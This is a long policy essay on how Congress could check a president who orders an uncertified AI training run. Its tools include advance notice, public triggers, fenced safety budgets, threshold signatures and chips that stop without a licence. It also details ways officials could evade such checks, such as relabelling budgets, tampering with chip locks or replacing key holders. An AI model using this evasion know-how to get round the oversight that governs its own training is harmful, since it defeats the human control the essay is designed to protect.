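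The rule should require a written order, signed by the president, that names the model, the agencies and contractors involved, and everyone paying for the training run. No agency should spend money or use computers on the run before the order exists. A foreign government or a friendly company could supply computing power much as Saudi Arabia supplied cash, so asking an outsider to conduct the run should count as ordering it. Bush's 1990 objection has less force here because diplomats need to sound out foreign governments on many subjects but rarely need to ask one to train a model above a fixed threshold.

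To see how much the deadline matters, suppose that a president signs an order for two uncertified runs. One trains a new model for 60 days. The other takes an almost finished model and trains it further for 36 hours. If both begin as soon as the rule allows, Congress hears about them at these times:

| Rule | 60-day run | 36-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| "Timely fashion", as the Justice Department read it in 1986 | Possibly after it ends | Possibly after it ends |
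| Within 48 hours of the order | 58 days before it ends | 12 hours after it ends |
| Seven days before the start | 67 days before it ends | 8.5 days before it ends |

The 48-hour rule works fairly well for the 60-day training run. If somebody sued at once and the case moved as fast as the steel case, the Supreme Court would rule on day 57, three days before training ended. But the short run would be over before Congress knew about it, and staff could already have copied the model. A 290-day silence like the one after the January 1986 finding would be long enough for four 60-day runs and most of a fifth.

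Notice should therefore come seven days before a training run starts, to give the board time to file the lawsuit that automatically suspends the run. A president's objection that an emergency cannot wait a week is unconvincing for a long run, because a model that takes 60 days to train would not be ready for a threat that arrives tomorrow. The objection is stronger if engineers need a few hours of extra training to make a model defend hospitals against a cyberattack. The board should be able to certify such a run overnight, and if it refuses, Congress can vote under the fast-track rules it adopted in advance.

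The notice should go at the same hour to all members of both intelligence committees, the party leaders in each chamber, and the appropriations committees, which control the money. Recipients should be free to consult staff with security clearances. Notice limited to the eight leaders would reach four people from each party, so a president could not lawfully inform only allies, but the eight would struggle to judge whether a run had crossed the threshold if they could not consult an engineer.

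### Notice from the president, the board or an automatic trigger

The president is the obvious person to send the notice because nobody else is certain to know about the order. In 1987, the Iran-Contra committees wanted the president to have this duty so that responsibility would be clear. But a president who has already defied the board may well ignore this duty too, and would probably be immune from prosecution for doing so. Congress should therefore also require the project's director to sign the notice, and make it a crime for the director to start the run without sending it, though the president could pardon that crime.

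Placing the duty to notify Congress on the board would give it to people with a strong reason to speak. The board would notify Congress within 24 hours of learning that a run had started or was about to start without a certificate. But it can report only what it knows, and officials may lie to it. In May 1986 Poindexter told Shultz that the Iran initiative was over, just as McFarlane's mission to Tehran was getting under way. If a president could keep such a secret from the secretary of state, a safety board might also miss an entire second project. A president could also dismiss the board's members before they notified Congress.

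A public trigger deals with dismissal better because it does not depend on anyone deciding to raise the alarm. It is a rule under which a defined event automatically causes a public notice. For the example board, it could work in four steps:

1. Every Monday the board tells the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, whether any covered run lacks a certificate. At least one member from outside the president's party must sign the statement.
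2. If the statement reports an uncertified run, the office immediately informs Congress.
3. If no valid statement arrives by Tuesday evening, the office asks the project for an explanation and tells Congress that the statement is missing.
4. After a fixed period, the office publishes a sentence that Congress wrote in advance, stating either that an uncertified run has begun or that the board has failed to report.

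If the president dismissed the whole board on Sunday, Congress would know by Wednesday morning that something was wrong. The office could probably operate independently of the president even after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because it would only publish information. A late statement might sometimes cause a false alarm, but one phone call could clear it up. More seriously, new members might sign false statements, or honest members might not know about a secret run. Contractors and engineers should therefore be required to tell the office about any covered run for which they have not seen a certificate. North's contractors would probably have ignored such a requirement because they profited from the secrecy, but a run needs many engineers and only one has to report it.

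Congress should also bar officials from classifying the fact that a covered run exists or the fact that it has no certificate. The office could then publish its sentence, and an attorney general would find it harder to stop a prosecution by withholding secrets, as happened twice to Walsh. A president might still claim a constitutional right to keep these facts secret, but would have to make that claim openly in court.

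### Whether publicity would help rivals

Secrecy from Congress can save lives. In 1980 the Carter administration delayed telling the committees about its operation to smuggle six Americans out of Tehran, and a leak might have killed them. Notifying Congress of a training run would not normally put anyone in such danger. In Iran-Contra, secrecy kept Congress ignorant of things that foreign governments already knew. Iran knew who was supplying its missiles, and North testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about his work for the Contras.

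A public notice about an uncertified run would leave out the location, the size of the model and the training method, but foreign agencies would still learn that American experts had refused to approve the run and that the president considered it important enough to override them. A rival government that feared falling behind might respond by cutting its own safety checks, which would make the world more dangerous even if the notice stopped the American run.

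Congress could reduce this risk by publishing the notice 14 days after the run starts, while still informing its committees a week before the start. The public would then have 46 days to react to a 60-day run. The 36-hour run would be over before the public notice appeared, so stopping it would depend on the board's lawsuit and on the members of Congress who already knew.

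## Border wall transfers, withheld aid and fenced safety budgets

A president can also weaken a safety board openly, by taking the money that pays for its evidence. In the example project, $2 billion of the $10 billion appropriation is a fenced budget, meaning Congress has reserved it for safety work. If that work stopped, the board would have no test results to judge and would have to refuse every run or approve runs without evidence. Donald Trump's administrations have moved money to a purpose that Congress had declined to fund in full, and have withheld other money until it expired. A president could do either to a safety budget.

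### How Congress controls money

Under the Constitution, money can leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law. Congress divides the money among accounts and sets an amount, a purpose and usually a deadline for each, often the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. An agency loses any money it has not obligated by the deadline, meaning committed through a contract, a grant or a similar promise. It has another five years to pay the bills from the obligations it made in time.

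*Legal Authority to Repurpose Funds for Border Barrier Construction* (Elsea and Liu, 2019) describes two of the basic rules. An agency may spend an appropriation only on the purposes Congress approved, and may transfer money between accounts only when a law allows it. The Antideficiency Act also bars officials from committing more than Congress has appropriated. Knowingly and wilfully violating the Act is a crime, though prosecutors have apparently never charged anyone with it.

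Moving money within one account is called reprogramming. Agencies can usually do this without a new law, though they often have to notify the appropriations committees. Moving money between accounts is called a transfer and must be authorized by statute. Impoundment is when the executive branch delays or refuses to spend money that Congress has appropriated.

Congress often puts only a lump sum in the law and lists the intended uses in a committee report. In the 1970s, Congress used one such report to tell the Navy to adapt the fighter aircraft that the Air Force had chosen. The Navy picked a different aircraft, and the losing manufacturer protested. Congress's auditors, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), ruled that the instruction did not bind the Navy because Congress had left it out of the act. The Supreme Court took the same view of committee reports in *Lincoln v. Vigil*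 (1993) and held that courts generally cannot review how an agency divides a lump sum.

Agencies used to follow these reports anyway, because they would need the committees' goodwill the next year. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal research group, writes in *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) that the Trump administration frequently ignored instructions that appeared only in reports. If the $2 billion for safety appeared only in a report, the project's director could lawfully spend all of it on training.

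### The border wall

Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion for barriers on the Mexican border during a partial government shutdown that lasted 35 days. Congress granted $1.375 billion. On 15 February 2019 he signed that act, declared a national emergency and announced that he would find more money elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Border Barrier Funding* lists three sources:

- **Seized assets.** About $601 million came from a Treasury fund that supports law enforcement.
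- **Defence transfers.** The Pentagon moved $2.5 billion into its counter-drug account, from which another statute, known as section 284, let it build fences against smugglers. Sections 8005 and 9002 of the 2019 defence appropriations act allowed up to $6 billion of such transfers.
- **Military construction.** A power known as section 2808, available only in a declared emergency, let the defence secretary redirect up to $3.6 billion. He deferred about 127 building projects to pay for 11 stretches of barrier, as the Congressional Research Service's *Military Funding for Southwest Border Barriers* records.

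Together these came to $6.7 billion, almost five times what Congress had granted.

The main dispute was over section 8005, which allowed transfers only for "unforeseen military requirements" and never for an item that Congress had denied. Opponents said Congress had obviously denied the wall money. The administration answered that Congress had turned down a request from the Department of Homeland Security and had never considered one for the Pentagon's counter-drug account. A district judge in California sided with the opponents in May 2019, but GAO, Congress's own auditor, sided with the administration that September.

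By then the Supreme Court had let the spending begin. In *Trump v. Sierra Club* (2019), five justices suspended the judge's order in a single paragraph, partly because the plaintiffs, an environmental group and a coalition of border communities, probably had "no cause of action". This meant that even if the spending had injured them, Congress had probably given them no right to enforce this limit. Justice Stephen Breyer would have let the government sign contracts before the money expired on 30 September but not start building. A year later, with the contracts in place, the plaintiffs asked the Court to stop construction. The Court refused, again by five votes to four. In *Trump v. Sierra Club* (2020), Breyer wrote that he feared the temporary order had in effect become the final judgment.

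An appeals court ruled the border wall transfers unlawful in June 2020. Joe Biden stopped the construction when he took office in January 2021, and that July the Supreme Court set aside the lower courts' judgments because circumstances had changed. A Texas county won an order against the use of section 2808 but lost on appeal for lack of standing. The House of Representatives also sued. A judge dismissed its case for lack of standing, an appeals court revived it, and the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court's ruling once the dispute was over.

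By Biden's inauguration the Pentagon had made about $10 billion available for the wall and paid out $5.3 billion of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Update on Military Funding for the Border Wall* (2021). The Pentagon estimated that suspending and ending the contracts might cost another $1.4 billion. An election ended the transfers after almost two years, and no court decision against them survived. In 2025 the Pentagon again diverted more than $2 billion to border operations. Lawmakers found that other agencies had not repaid most of that money, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon diverted over 2 billion from barracks schools to fund border mission* (2025).

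### Foreign aid and the 45-day rule

Richard Nixon withheld billions of dollars that Congress had appropriated, and states, organisations and individuals brought more than 60 lawsuits against him. Courts consistently rejected his claim that the Constitution let him withhold the money. Congress then passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which requires a president who wants to cancel funding to send Congress a special message. The president may withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress considers the request, but must release it if Congress does not pass a bill approving the cancellation.

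In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel money fewer than 45 days before it expires, then withholds it until the deadline passes. On 28 August 2025, 33 days before the end of the fiscal year, Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid. Aid organisations were already suing over $4 billion of it, and on 3 September a district judge, Amir Ali, ordered the government to commit the money.

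The Supreme Court suspended that part of Ali's order on 26 September, four days before the deadline. Its brief order in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025) held that the 1974 act probably bars private groups from suing under the general law on agency action. It also gave more weight to the harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs than to the groups' harm. The Court called this a preliminary view and did not decide whether a pocket rescission is legal.

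Elena Kagan, dissenting with Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, quoted the act's first section, under which nothing in the act affects the "claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment". I agree with her that it would be hard to write a clearer sentence.

 She added that only a month earlier the government had told an appeals court that such suits were allowed.

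The act lets the comptroller general, who heads GAO, sue for the release of money. But the comptroller general must first notify Congress and then wait 25 days of session, so a president who withholds money late in September can make the suit useless. A comptroller general has sued only once, in 1975, and dropped the case when the government released the money. Even so, GAO found in 2025 that the administration had unlawfully withheld money for vehicle chargers, libraries, Head Start preschools and medical research.

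In 2026 the administration waited even longer, until 25 September, before moving to cancel about $810 million from 11 accounts. Five days were left in the fiscal year, and the House was away until after the elections. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026) concluded four days later that a president may not withhold money past its expiry date. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, called GAO "hyper partisan". The White House argues that the tactic is legal because the Impoundment Control Act does not expressly prohibit it, according to Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026).

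Several states, education groups and housing groups sued. The housing groups did best at first, when Judge Jia Cobb suspended the 30 September deadline for about $56 million of housing counselling grants so that they would not lose the money before she had heard both sides (Hood-Nuño (2026), *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*). The government objected that a court cannot override a deadline set by Congress.

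By early October, no court had upheld a pocket rescission on the merits (Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*). Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, said members were considering language against the tactic for the 2027 spending bills. Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that Republicans had blocked such language before (Roll Call, *Appropriators seek ways to curb Trump’s spending cancellations*, 2026). Congress has an early chance to settle the matter at the 11 December funding deadline.

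### What could happen to the $2 billion

The housing case gives a rough measure of how much a president can hold back. Five days before the deadline, the administration moved to cancel $56.1 million of a $57.5 million appropriation, or almost 98%, according to the National Urban League's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The same share of the safety budget would be $1.95 billion.

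How much a president could move instead depends on how Congress wrote the fence. The table assumes money expires after one year, except in the last row. The two amounts in each row are alternatives, because money moved to training cannot also expire.

| Where the $2 billion appears | Could move to training | Could let expire |
|---|---|---|
| Only in a committee report | $2 billion | $1.95 billion |
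| In its own account, with transfers limited to 5% | $100 million | $1.95 billion |
| In its own account at the Pentagon, with the 2019 transfer powers | $2 billion | $1.95 billion |
| In its own account, with no transfers and no expiry date | Nothing | Nothing, but could delay all of it |

The third row follows from the 2019 transfer powers, whose $6 billion ceiling was three times the safety budget. To use them, the president would have to call the training run an unforeseen military requirement. If Congress had refused a request for more training money, the president's lawyers could reuse the wall argument and say that Congress had never refused a transfer from this account. Withholding the amounts in the right-hand column would be unlawful on GAO's reading of the 1974 act, but the foreign aid expired despite that reading.

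Relabelling could do more damage than either method. Training a model to follow instructions can make it safer and also more useful, and safety researchers need powerful models to study. A director could therefore describe a large training run as the creation of a test subject. Suppose the safety account, with the 5% limit, holds $1.2 billion for computing, $500 million for staff and $300 million for grants to outside laboratories:

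1. The director transfers $100 million of the grant money to training.
2. The director charges $1.2 billion of computing for the main run to the safety account.
3. The budget office withholds the other $200 million of grants and three-quarters of the staff money, and $575 million expires.

Only $125 million, about 6% of the fenced budget, pays for real safety work, while training gets $9.3 billion instead of $8 billion. The project's accounts would still show $1.325 billion spent on safety. Congress could block the largest item by forbidding the project to spend safety money on any run above the certification threshold. Researchers would then have to study models trained with other money, which seems a minor drawback.

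### Longer deadlines, transfer bans and lawsuits

Money without an expiry date would defeat a pocket rescission, because the president could not hold it until it expired. Two-year money would only postpone the problem. Even if the money never expired, a president could still break up the safety teams by delaying it, because a researcher whose salary stops in January will not wait until October for Congress to win the dispute. Congress could make a quarter of the money available on the first day of each quarter without action by the budget office, but the project's managers could still refuse to hire.

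A ban on transfers has to cover every statute that might permit one. The House passed a defence bill for 2020 that would have prohibited using the bill's funds for the wall, but Congress dropped the ban from the final law. A clause fencing off a safety budget should forbid transfer or reprogramming under "this or any other Act", and should be permanent, because courts usually presume that a clause in an annual spending law lasts one year.

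Even a perfect ban would protect only the safety account. Section 2808 applies "without regard to any other provision of law" and covers military construction money, so a president might try to use it to build a data centre for a second project. After the wall dispute, Congress capped domestic projects under that section at $100 million per emergency, which would pay for only a small part of a centre able to train the largest models.

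The wall's opponents and the aid groups lost to the objection that they had no right to sue. Congress should write that right into the statute, specify who holds it, and state that the 1974 act does not prevent the suit. The statute should also keep disputed money available until the case ends. Breyer noted in 2019 that the Supreme Court had never endorsed awarding money after an appropriation lapses, so Congress should not rely on a judge's general powers to award it.

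Plaintiffs must also stand to lose something when money is withheld. About 175 housing organisations expected to share the counselling money. If the project did all its safety work in-house, hardly anyone outside it would suffer a direct loss when the money stopped. The $300 million of outside grants would therefore also create potential plaintiffs, especially if Congress distributed it by a formula that entitled each qualifying laboratory to a definite share. University laboratories could sue at less risk than an engineer who needs a security clearance to keep working.

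### Making training money depend on safety money

These protections all leave the president free to train while the safety teams wait for a judge. A spending condition can instead make training wait for safety spending. The example budget gives training four dollars for each safety dollar, so Congress could require that total spending on capability work never exceed four times what the project has already paid out for safety.

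Under that rule, a president who allowed only $125 million of genuine safety work could spend just $500 million on training, and the other $7.5 billion would stay unavailable. The president could no longer withhold safety money without losing training money. The condition uses the spending power as a veto. Congress does not have to order anyone to stop, because no money is available until the required event has happened. A certification gate works similarly, and Congress could build one into the budget by providing that no money from any act may pay for a covered run without the board's certificate.

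Presidents have obeyed some bans of this kind. In 1973 Congress attached a ban on American combat in Cambodia to spending laws the government needed. Nixon had vetoed an immediate cut-off, but he accepted one that took effect on 15 August, and the bombing stopped that day.

Barack Obama's administration broke a spending condition in 2014. The defence appropriations act barred the use of its money to move a prisoner out of Guantánamo Bay without 30 days' notice to Congress. The administration gave no such notice before exchanging five Taliban prisoners for Bowe Bergdahl, a captured American soldier. GAO found that the Pentagon had illegally spent $988,400 and violated the Antideficiency Act, but nobody faced charges. In its defence, the administration said that Bergdahl's life was in danger and that the notice rule would have interfered with the president's constitutional duties.

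The prisoner exchange was quick and cheap, while the bombing needed new money every week. A 60-day training run is more like the bombing because it needs power, chips and staff throughout. The finance officers who approve its payments can be personally liable for illegal ones. A cloud company would also have reason to hesitate, because a contract that exceeds an appropriation may not bind the government to pay. Training an existing model for another 36 hours is more like the prisoner exchange, and could finish before an auditor began reviewing it.

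Good safety researchers are scarce, so under the four-to-one rule a project that could not hire them fast enough would have to stop useful work or waste money to keep the ratio. The rule also gives a president more reason to relabel other spending as safety, since each mislabelled dollar would allow four more to be spent on training. Someone has to decide what counts as safety spending. If the board decides, a president can dismiss its members, and *Bowsher v. Synar* suggests that Congress cannot give GAO the power to release the money, because that would be executive work. Congress could reduce the room for judgement by counting only salaries in a separate safety division, payments to outside laboratories, and computing time that the division controls.

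### Classified accounts

These designs depend on people seeing where the money goes. For much of the defence and intelligence budget, the public law lists large totals under vague headings, and the details are in a classified annex. The annex binds the executive only if Congress gives it the force of law. A safety fence that existed only in an annex without that force would be as weak as one in a committee report, and fewer people would know if an agency broke it.

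Outside laboratories could not sue over grants they did not know existed. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a taxpayer had no standing to demand the CIA's accounts, although the Constitution requires the government to publish a regular statement of its spending. The CIA also has special authority to spend money on confidential purposes, and the law requires no accounting beyond a certificate signed by its director.

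A president could also pay for the run with money from outside the project. American intelligence programmes received about $106 billion in 2024, more than ten times the example budget. If the spending condition covered only the project's $10 billion, officials could charge the run to an intelligence account without changing the four-to-one ratio. Applying the condition to all federal money would make that illegal, but auditors would still have to find the payment. They would have the same difficulty with foreign money, such as the Saudi payments to the Contras.

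Congress could require the project to publish its total safety and training spending every quarter, whichever accounts paid for it, and let GAO staff with clearances check the figures against invoices and computer logs. A rival government would learn roughly how much the United States was spending, though it could already guess much of that from the power plants and chip orders. The auditors would have the most trouble with a training run on computers that an intelligence agency had bought years earlier for another purpose, because it might produce no large new invoice.

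## Dual-key missiles and shared technical control of compute

Auditors may miss a training run on computers that an intelligence agency already owns. A lock on the computers would work even if auditors found no invoice for the run. One such lock is multi-party control, in which a system runs only if several separate key holders consent. Britain and the United States used this arrangement for nuclear missiles on airfields in eastern England, where each government held one of the two keys needed to fire a missile.

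### The Thor missiles in Britain

The Thor missile carried a 1.44-megaton warhead 1,500 miles, far enough to reach the Soviet Union from England but not from America. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American government wanted the missiles in England quickly. The first arrived in 1958, and all 60 were in place by April 1960. The Labour opposition was attacking the British government over American nuclear operations on British soil. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) quotes the British government's request for a clause "which would at least appear to give the UK some physical control".

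The agreement, printed in the UK Government's *Exchange of Notes* (1958), gave Britain ownership of the missiles and required British crews to operate them. The United States kept ownership, custody and control of the warheads. Launching the missiles was "a matter for joint decision by the two Governments". The arrangement would last at least five years, after which either side could end it with six months' notice.

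The two keys physically enforced that promise. A launch order had to come down two separate chains of command, one from the US Strategic Air Command and one from the British Air Ministry. At the launch site, a Royal Air Force (RAF) officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could launch an armed missile alone.

The United States could have had a stronger veto by storing the warheads away from the missiles, as the first plans assumed. But making the missiles ready would have taken 57 hours with the warheads at a central depot or 24 hours with them at the main bases, compared with 15 minutes if they were already fitted. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, and in May 1960 officials decided to keep the warheads fitted permanently. That month Secretary of State Christian Herter received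 a warning that one firing key would be the only real American control, and that Britain could claim exclusive custody on the same grounds. A president in an AI race could similarly demand to keep the formal veto but remove whatever makes it slow.

### Would both vetoes have held?

The strength of the British and American vetoes depended heavily on who staffed the missile sites. Twigge and Scott find it "virtually inconceivable" that anyone could have overridden the British veto, because all but one of the people involved in each launch were British. They are less sure of the American veto, and think it "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed the missiles during a crisis. In 1960 an RAF officer armed one by accident, and engineers then corrected the fault in all the missiles. Another officer recalled that finding ways around the dual keys was "a game we all played", apparently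 to improve the system.

The keys also controlled only the launch, not the preparations for it. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Air Marshal Kenneth Cross brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. Historians have found no sign that leaders in Washington knew. A president could likewise have the chips reserved, the data loaded and the staff waiting before asking anyone to approve a run, and then blame the key holders for each day the chips sat idle.

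Control over American weapons without a second key was weaker. In *Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Scott writes that 24 British bombers were loaded with American nuclear bombs during the crisis, contrary to the rules on American custody.

Even a perfect British veto would have covered only 60 missiles. The United States had about 5,000 other warheads that could strike the Soviet Union, so a president could have started a nuclear war without Britain's key. For American nuclear forces based in Britain, the two governments relied on a consultation procedure agreed in June 1958 and reaffirmed by later leaders, according to *A matter of joint decision*.

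Britain's key also depended on paying for the missiles. Lord Kennet asked in Parliament what it would cost to have a British "finger on the safety catch" for the American cruise missiles about to arrive (Hansard, 1983). The minister replied that Britain had owned and manned Thor, then discussed what it would cost Britain to provide 160 cruise missiles itself. The cruise missiles that arrived had American crews and no British key.

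### Codes that leave the president in charge

In June 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons the United States had sent to NATO commands in Europe, for both American and allied forces. The modern form of these locks is the permissive action link, which the Thor missiles never had. It prevents arming or launching until someone enters the right code, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*.

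The science adviser Jerome Wiesner listed four aims for these locks in a memo attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). In rising order of difficulty, the locks could guard against a psychotic individual, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces under great tension, or keep a weapon unusable after an organised group or foreign power seized it. Wiesner thought the last aim needed further work on devices that would destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock.

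None of these aims involves restraining the president. The codes could be held at any level of command, and every level answers to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Harris and Harris looked to the nuclear chain of command for ways to stop one person from using AI unchecked. An AGI project that used similar codes would be safer from thieves and rogue engineers, but would still run whatever the president ordered.

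The usual argument for letting the president alone order a nuclear launch is speed. A Russian missile could arrive in about 30 minutes, which might leave the president less than ten to decide. Decisions about a 60-day training run do not have to be made that quickly, so a project could require several people's consent without losing much time, provided they answered promptly.

### Dividing one approval among several holders

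A threshold scheme lets any *k* of *n* holders act together, while fewer than *k* can do nothing. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret number so that any *k* holders can recover it. His method uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a quadratic curve, and *k* determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1.

Suppose there are five holders and any three should be able to recover the secret, which is 7. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 17, a prime number:

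1. The person setting up the scheme picks two random numbers, here 4 and 1, and writes f(x) = 7 + 4x + x². The secret is the value at x = 0.
2. Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. After division by 17, the five shares are 12, 2, 11, 5 and 1.
3. Holders 1, 2 and 3 meet. For these three positions, the value at zero is 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). That gives 36 − 6 + 11 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7.
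4. If only holders 1 and 2 meet, they learn nothing. A third share of 11 would make the secret 7, a share of 12 would make it 8, and each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one third share.

Real systems use much larger primes, so nobody can guess the secret.

The method can protect a finished model. If the project encrypts the model's weights and divides the decryption key, nobody can continue training that model unless enough key holders take part. This would help with the 36-hour run in the earlier example, which gave Congress little warning. It would not stop a run that starts from scratch, because there are no weights to unlock.

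Shamir's basic method also exposes the whole secret to whoever combines the shares, and that person could keep a copy. For repeated approvals, cryptographers use threshold signatures, in which each holder contributes part of a digital signature and nobody assembles the full signing key. The holders can then approve one named run without giving anyone the power to approve the next. They should also create the key jointly, because a single official who created it could keep a copy.

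### Chips that stop without a licence

A signature restrains a training run only if the computers check it. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip or its supporting electronics that enforces or verifies a rule about the chip's use. One proposed type would work like this:

1. The holders jointly sign a licence that covers certain chips for a fixed period or amount of computation.
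2. Each chip checks the signature against a public key stored in its hardware.
3. The chip counts down as it works, and slows or stops when the licence runs out unless a new one has arrived.

This is a certification gate in hardware, because work stops when a licence expires unless the holders renew it. A 60-day run would need nine seven-day licences. If the holders withdrew consent on day 20, the run would stop on day 21. With 30-day licences, it would continue until day 30.

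Short licences give more control but make an interruption more likely, and a 36-hour run could finish within a single seven-day licence that the holders had approved for something else. It is hard to determine from a chip's calculations whether it is training a forbidden model or testing an approved one. Some designs would therefore let small groups of chips run without a licence and require one only to connect the thousands needed for a large run. Such a rule would not stop a prohibited run that used few chips.

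Some of the technology needed for shared control of compute already exists. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sells data-centre chips that can prove to a remote computer which low-level software they are running. In December 2025 it said it had built optional software to let customers check where their chips are. Intel has sold server processors with features that a customer unlocks by buying a licence. These products help owners manage their own machines, which is much easier than restraining an owner who does not want to comply.

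Chips that can enforce limits against their owner's wishes are mostly still designs. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie proposes putting thousands of small, independent security blocks in each chip, all checking for a valid licence, so that an attacker could not succeed by disabling only one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a national project to research hardware controls, with international collaboration on standards, mainly to verify future treaties. Nvidia opposes compulsory shutdown features, and wrote in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. Congress would probably have to require such features and then wait for a new generation of chips.

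### What a president could do about the lock

Suppose each of the example board's five members holds one share of the signing key, and a licence needs four shares. The president can dismiss the three members who refuse, but that does not transfer their shares. The project must still be able to replace shares when a member dies or resigns, and whoever runs that procedure controls the veto. If the energy secretary's staff run it, new members could have working shares within hours, before the Senate had confirmed anyone.

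Congress could require four existing holders to approve any replacement, but three dismissals would then leave only two, and the system might stay locked permanently. A court could keep sealed reserve shares and release each one only to a member whom the Senate had confirmed. The lock would then enforce the appointment rules, so an acting official could not sign on the first day.

The president could also send engineers to the data centre to tamper with the chips. A government that owns a data centre supplies its guards, technicians and electricity, and can work on the chips for as long as it likes. Designers can make tampering slower, more expensive and easier to detect, but they should not promise that a lock will hold indefinitely against a state that owns the hardware. Some nuclear weapons damage their own critical parts if someone attempts unauthorised access. A project could design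 its chips to do the same, but a false alarm might then destroy equipment worth billions of dollars.

The government would need time to order, manufacture and install replacement chips. If that took eight months, the lock would delay the president longer than the Senate took to fill Christopher Hanson's seat on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If suitable chips without locks were already running in commercial data centres, the delay would last only as long as it took to move the work there. Nearly all the AI chips now in use lack such a lock, so it would become effective only as newer, locked chips made the old ones too slow to matter.

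A lock can still raise the alarm even if the government eventually breaks it. If every chip regularly sends the Government Accountability Office a signed statement that its licence is valid, missing statements could set off the public trigger. The president would then have to explain why several thousand chips had stopped sending them at once.

### Holders outside the executive branch

If *k* of *n* key holders must approve a run, any *n* − *k* + 1 can block it. A president who commands *m* of the holders needs *k* − *m* more to approve. If the threshold is five of seven and two holders are executive officials, the president must persuade three of the other five. If all seven are federal employees who answer to the president, the threshold gives no protection.

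A president would struggle to command members of Congress, but they probably cannot hold shares of the key. In *INS v. Chadha* the Supreme Court rejected vetoes by Congress that bypass the president, and in 1991 it struck down a review board of members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports. Requiring a new law for each run would be legally safer than giving a senator a key.

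Judges have life tenure, so a president cannot dismiss them for refusing. But the Constitution limits them to judicial work, and deciding whether a model is too dangerous looks like running the project. A judge might be able to release a share after checking that the board had issued a valid certificate, much as judges already examine applications for surveillance warrants. That check would be narrow enough to complete in a day. The run could still proceed if a newly appointed board approved it.

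Companies are the most practical key holders because chipmakers already control the signing keys for their low-level software. A president cannot dismiss a company's staff but can threaten its contracts and exports, as the government did with Anthropic. A chipmaker might also want the run to go ahead because it sells the chips. Two rival firms would be better than one, although both might depend on the same government for business.

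Allied governments are the hardest to command. The president can threaten them with tariffs or withdraw military support, but cannot dismiss their ministers or order their officials to sign. In a crisis they may still hesitate to refuse. On 27 October 1962 Harold Caccia, the top official in the British Foreign Office, advised that if Kennedy decided to attack Cuba, Britain should not ask him for more time. He thought the request would do lasting damage without changing the outcome, and that Kennedy would conclude Britain "had wanted to chicken out". Caccia was writing about diplomacy, not the Thor keys, but an ally asked to approve an urgent training run would have similar worries.

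### Forethought's nine-country project

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, makes the most detailed case for giving allies a share of control. It proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international body that ran early communications satellites, with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four matter to the supply of advanced chips.

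Forethought expects that countries in a joint project would each demand checks on the others, making an AI-enabled dictatorship less likely than under an American project. Pooling their resources might also give them a larger lead over rivals, and so more time to pause. The drawbacks it lists are slower decisions, the risk of falling behind, and the difficulty of keeping secrets with more participants.

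The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could pass them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. These include deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not starting a training run, so the voting rule would let a president approve the example run even if all eight allies objected. However, the draft treaty also requires development to follow a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes, and that policy could require a wider vote on each large run.

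The technical controls are stricter. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the key so that six of the nine founders had to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Any four allies could therefore block a president. But any six allies could unlock the model without the United States, which the Thor arrangement would not have allowed. Congress would be more likely to accept a rule that required the American share plus five others, which would still let four allies block a run.

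Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes putting half of the computing power on American territory and half in other member countries, with kill switches available to the leaders of every founding member. It acknowledges in a footnote that the United States plausibly would not accept the switches. It suggests that each country could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. It also says that its author has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the proposal.

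The Thor case supports putting chips on allied soil. A British key holder inside an American data centre would be in the same weak position as the lone American officer at an RAF launch site. A British data centre with British staff would be much harder for a president to take over. Suppose half the project's computers were in America and a run needed all of the project's computers for 60 days. The American half could complete the run alone in about 120 days, provided the work divided evenly. The allies' refusal would then delay the run by about two months, and a president who seized the American half could shorten that delay by adding chips to it.

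### Deadlock, lost shares and attack

Every extra holder can be ill, out of contact or simply undecided. Suppose there are five holders and each has an independent 5% chance of being unreachable on a given day:

| Approvals required | Chance that enough holders are reachable | Holders needed to block a run |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 77.4% | 1 |
| Four of five | 97.7% | 2 |
| Three of five | 99.9% | 3 |

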